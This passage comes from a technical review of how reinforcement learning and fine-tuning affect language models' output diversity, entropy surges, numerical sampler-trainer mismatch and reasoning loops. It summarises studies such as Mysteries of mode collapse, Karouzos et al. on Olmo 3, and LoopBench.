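As the policy spreads out, its attempts differ more and interfere less. Training can then reinforce the right ones again, which makes the attempts more alike and sets up the next surge. Li, Im and Li support this account with measurements showing that wrong attempts interfered more strongly with the others before a surge than after it.

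The researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints and measured the share of sentences that recurred within an attempt. This share rose when entropy surged and often stayed high after entropy had fallen. A likely reason is that some repetitive attempts still completed the task, so the reward reinforced the repetition along with the success. High entropy therefore doesn't rule out repetition, and neither does a return to lower entropy.

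In one run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on the shopping task did not recover from a surge, and its reward fell to zero. Li, Im and Li then added a small classifier that learns to tell right attempts from wrong ones by the model's internal activations, which pushes the activations for the two kinds apart. With this addition, the same model succeeded on 79.7% of shopping tasks. Average success improved in all 16 comparisons across models, tasks and training methods. This fits the explanation, although the extra training signal could also help in other ways.

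The surges are evidence against the idea that reward training always has a single low-entropy end point. Training could still have an attractor, because an attractor can be a cycle as well as a point. Showing that this cycle is an attractor would require disturbing a run and checking that it returned to the cycle. Not all agents cycle. The first version of Verma's search agent declined for 250 steps, although a longer run might have looked different.

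### Crashes caused by numerical mismatch

Some runs fail because of the software, as in the Ring-Zero tests, where the sampling and training programs computed different probabilities for the same tokens. The update uses the ratio of the new probability to the one used for sampling. If the sampler gave a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer computes 0.007, the ratio is 0.7 before any learning has happened. A clipping limit of 20% then blocks any update on that token that would lower its probability.

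In MiniMax-M1, the largest discrepancies came from the final layer, which produces the token scores. Computing it at higher precision raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.987 to 0.997, according to the summary of the report. Khatri and colleagues tested the same fix on their 8-billion-parameter model, and the estimated ceiling on its accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. A mismatch can therefore limit accuracy without crashing the run, so a plateau doesn't have to come from lost entropy.

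Compressing the sampler to save memory can make the gap much larger. Verma measured a KL divergence of 6.86 between a sampler with 4-bit weights and the uncompressed model, compared with 0.0055 for one 8-bit format. The 4-bit sampler's text looked normal, so reading samples would not have exposed the problem.

The best way to separate the two explanations is to fix the numerical gap between the programs without changing the reward. The Ring-Zero team did this, but few other runs have included this test. Logging the gap is still useful without it. If the gap grows before entropy or reward changes, the software is a plausible cause. If it stays small throughout, the reward or the update rule is a more likely cause. Loops are unlikely to cause a large gap, because both programs give looped tokens probabilities close to one.

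A sudden spike in a training log doesn't necessarily indicate repetition or mode collapse. In one ERPO run, the estimated KL divergence from the reference model jumped enough to raise the three-run average to 521. One update later, the average was 0.026. The K3 estimator used here can become very large when a token is far less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The quick return suggests that a few such tokens caused the spike while the policy hardly changed.

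## Observations of released models

People who use a released model can't see its training logs, so they have to infer the effects of training from the model's responses. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early attempt to do this. It compared text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3 model, which was trained only to predict text.

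### The same answer every time

When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, even at temperature 1. It often gave a single token more than 99% of the probability. The original model's replies varied widely.

Random numbers showed the same contrast. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Its most likely number changed with the wording of the prompt, but was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70%. The tuned model could still produce a broad distribution. When the prompt imitated a Python session that prints a random number, its probabilities were fairly even.

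Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, responses followed the usual template until a nonsense token derailed them. A simple example shows why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety. Suppose the usual token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.99%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally:

| Temperature | Usual token | Sensible alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
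|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.4% | 3.7% | 54.9% |

Between 1.4 and 1.9, almost all the probability that the usual token loses goes to nonsense.

### Was RLHF the cause?

The post originally attributed the mode collapse to RLHF in its title and text. A correction, announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, says that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model but had fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the highest score.

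This rules out policy gradients as the cause, but not human preferences. If raters give top marks only to cautious, balanced answers, a model that imitates top-rated answers will learn to write that way. Selecting outputs by rating and then imitating them is a simple way to train on reward, even though the training step is supervised.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97 when given the original random-number prompt. Across four prompts, the untuned model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

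These tests are very small. The reply used only five prompts, each testing the choice of a single number. Two of the five imitate the output of a computer program, and text-davinci-002 had also given varied numbers on prompts of that kind.

The reply also repeated a storytelling test. In the original post, text-davinci-002 kept having the narrator leave early when it continued a story about a chatbot's lawyer. The reply got a similar result from davinci, with the narrator leaving in six of ten continuations and three others becoming repetitive. However, the reply sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

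One commenter on the reply found poems by text-davinci-003 much more alike than those by text-davinci-002, and argued that token-level entropy can fail to show this. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and whose stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model can have high entropy at each token and still always reach the same ending.

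The reply suggests that RLHF's KL penalty should keep entropy close to the original model's, but concedes that the bound behind this argument may be too loose to matter. It also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an example of RLHF lowering entropy. The exchange shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause strong mode collapse, but not that RLHF causes less.

### How much variety each training stage removes

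Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training gives better evidence. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, once after supervised fine-tuning and again after RLHF. RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike in wording and meaning, but not by a measure of how often they contradicted each other. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

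A stronger KL penalty further reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. This is surprising, because a stronger penalty should move the best policy closer to the more varied supervised model. The trained policies were probably some way from the optimum of their objective.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base model's outputs, so their results can't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell still cite their work in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* to support the claim that supervised models don't lose diversity.

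*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests 13 versions of Olmo 3, including the base model. Olmo 3 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RLVR. RLVR used no KL penalty.

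For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and measured how far apart they were in meaning. They removed the reasoning first, so the results describe only the final answers. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
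| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think version, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the entire net loss. In the Instruct version, it accounts for 58%, DPO for 35% and RLVR for 8%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think was trained on reasoning from only two models, while Instruct was trained on a broader mix of sources.

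Instruct's 38% loss of variety after supervised fine-tuning is a partial recovery. Its training started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%, and further supervised fine-tuning on the broader data restored some of that variety. A narrow policy can therefore regain variety if it is trained on responses that it no longer produces, which reward training can't provide.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence that RLVR is harmless. These models may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them little. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The averages also don't show a large loss on GSM8K, where the RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version.

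Some of the lost diversity was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. Nearly all of the measured drop on HumanEval therefore came from removing errors.

The trained models' stories were less varied than the base model's, even though stories have no wrong answers for training to remove. On a set of creative writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. For Think, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling similar stories in different words. A judge model preferred the trained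 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the way stories open and the way their emotional tone develops both became less varied, even when training used methods for preserving diversity.

Turning off Think's reasoning lowered its accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but didn't restore variety in its answers. The format of the response therefore doesn't explain the loss of variety.

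Other comparisons measure individual tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that alignment training cuts the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five. This doesn't measure how much the finished responses differ. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study from the open-model research group EleutherAI, measured variety in both token choices and whole outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

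The length of supervised fine-tuning matters as well as its data. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared a moderately trained checkpoint with one whose training loss had fallen almost to zero. Before reward training began, the two had similar accuracy on MATH-500 (15.2% and 15.8%), but the second had lost useful variety. Its per-token entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the first, and its pass@k was 27.0%, compared with 30.5%.

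### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Yue and others showed in 2025 that base models outperform RLVR-trained models when each problem gets many attempts. One interpretation is that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but less likely to solve problems it used to solve only occasionally.

Suppose there are two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02. RLVR changes these to 0.95 and 0.002:

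| Attempts per problem | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 16 | 64% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 70% |
| 4,096 | about 100% | about 100% |

The base model is ahead at 16 and 256 attempts. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but its solutions have become ten times rarer, so whether it appears unable to solve the problem depends on how many attempts its users can run.

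A high pass@k also doesn't always mean that a model can solve a problem. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A broader policy tries more distinct answers, so it benefits more from luck. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would remove this advantage.

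The loss of diversity may also come from an earlier training stage. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that pass@k fell rapidly during supervised fine-tuning while single-attempt accuracy rose, and that reinforcement learning didn't restore pass@k. If a model has gone through both stages, comparing it with the base model can't show that RLVR caused the loss.

The effect of RLVR alone on pass@k depends on the test. In the earlier comparison of entropy controls, RLVR raised average pass@64 with every method in the table, but ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch lowered pass@64 on MATH-500. Clip-Cov avoided that loss, so RLVR doesn't have to reduce pass@k.

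In the Olmo comparison, all models solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, despite large differences in single-attempt accuracy. On HumanEval, the Think version scored higher on single attempts (87.7% vs. 81.2%), but the Instruct version solved more problems within 16 attempts (98.2% vs. 95.7%). Both versions had gone through RLVR, so this kind of reversal can occur even when neither model is a base model.

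More recent work suggests that the starting data can have a lasting effect. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), Qwen3 models first imitated either diverse or similar worked solutions, then received the same reinforcement learning. After 75 steps, correct solutions from models that started with diverse examples shared fewer word pairs. This measures differences in wording, not in solution method.

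These comparisons don't settle whether RLVR can teach a model something new. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, the base model's pass@1,024 is 0.1%. For most users, this is a new ability, even though the base model technically had it. Training on that problem alone would be unlikely to produce this improvement, because only one group of eight responses in 125,000 would contain a correct one to reinforce. The improvement would more likely come from training on easier problems that need similar skills.

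### Do responses return after a disturbance?

The comparisons so far show that trained models produce fewer kinds of responses, but not that these responses are attractors. To test whether text-davinci-002 returns to its usual answer, *Mysteries of mode collapse* edited the model's reply to a variation of the question about bugs and let it continue at temperature 0.

Most small edits led back to the template. One edit inserted a remark that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model adapted to this for a while, but ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide. After another edit, the model instead concluded that bugs are probably real.

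These tests fit the definition of an attractor better than a count of similar responses would. But the post gives only a handful of examples and doesn't report how often the model returns to the same output. The final sentence may also depend mainly on the question, in which case editing the middle of the answer would have little effect on it.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, looked for attractors in Llama 2 by sampling 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" from each of two models, the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, at temperature 1. When plotted by meaning, the chat model's texts formed four separate clusters, while the base model's were scattered. The chat model's texts also shared more vocabulary, with an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model's.

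In another test, Mohammadi had each model invent 100 customers. The chat model's customers were almost all women, had only three nationalities, and were between 28 and 35 years old. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70.

These measurements show mode collapse, but the clusters alone don't show that they are attractors, because a model that picked one of four fixed texts at random would also produce four clusters. The evidence that the model returns to them is a single illustrated edit, in which Mohammadi changed "She was" to "She was not". The chat model's next few tokens had lower probabilities, and then it returned to one of its usual descriptions.

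Since the four clusters cover the chat model's usual output, almost any normal continuation would count as a return. A stronger test would make many different edits and count how often each response returned to the cluster it started in. If 60% of unedited responses fall into one cluster, a return rate of 60% for that cluster would be no evidence of attraction. Making the same edits to the base model's responses would show whether further training had made a difference. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

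### Loops of ideas

Reasoning models can get stuck in an idea before they start repeating words. *Circular Reasoning* studied this with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as finding hundreds of digits of a square root, and others require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The study counts numerical loops, which repeat digits, separately from statement loops, which repeat sentences:

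| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 28% | 13% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops are common in models with or without reasoning training, while statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. The two Phi-4 models again loop at nearly the same rate, although only the second went through reinforcement learning. The study used problems chosen to provoke loops. On the 2025 AIME, the two proprietary models in the table never looped. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

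To detect loops of ideas, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. In a response by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the sentences began cycling through the same few groups well before the text repeated word for word.

Statement loops often began when the model couldn't make progress and kept starting new attempts with words such as "But" or "Wait". These words became more frequent just before a loop, and the model paid more attention to earlier copies of them. The study concludes that this attention drives the loop, but the attention could also be a symptom of being stuck, and the measurements don't show which explanation is right.

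If ideas start to loop before the text does, the repetition should be predictable. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations and raised an alarm when its score stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, this caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses that didn't loop.

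The test used about equal numbers of looping and normal responses, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detector flagged 76% of looping responses and 28% of normal ones. If only 5% of responses loop, about one in eight flagged responses would be a loop, so stopping every flagged response would mostly interrupt normal reasoning.

Once a loop formed, the activations also became almost identical from one cycle to the next. This shows that the model's internal state repeats along with the text, but not that it would return to the loop after a disturbance. A direct test would be to insert a useful hint or an unrelated sentence early on, while the wording is still changing, and count how often the model goes back to the same idea.
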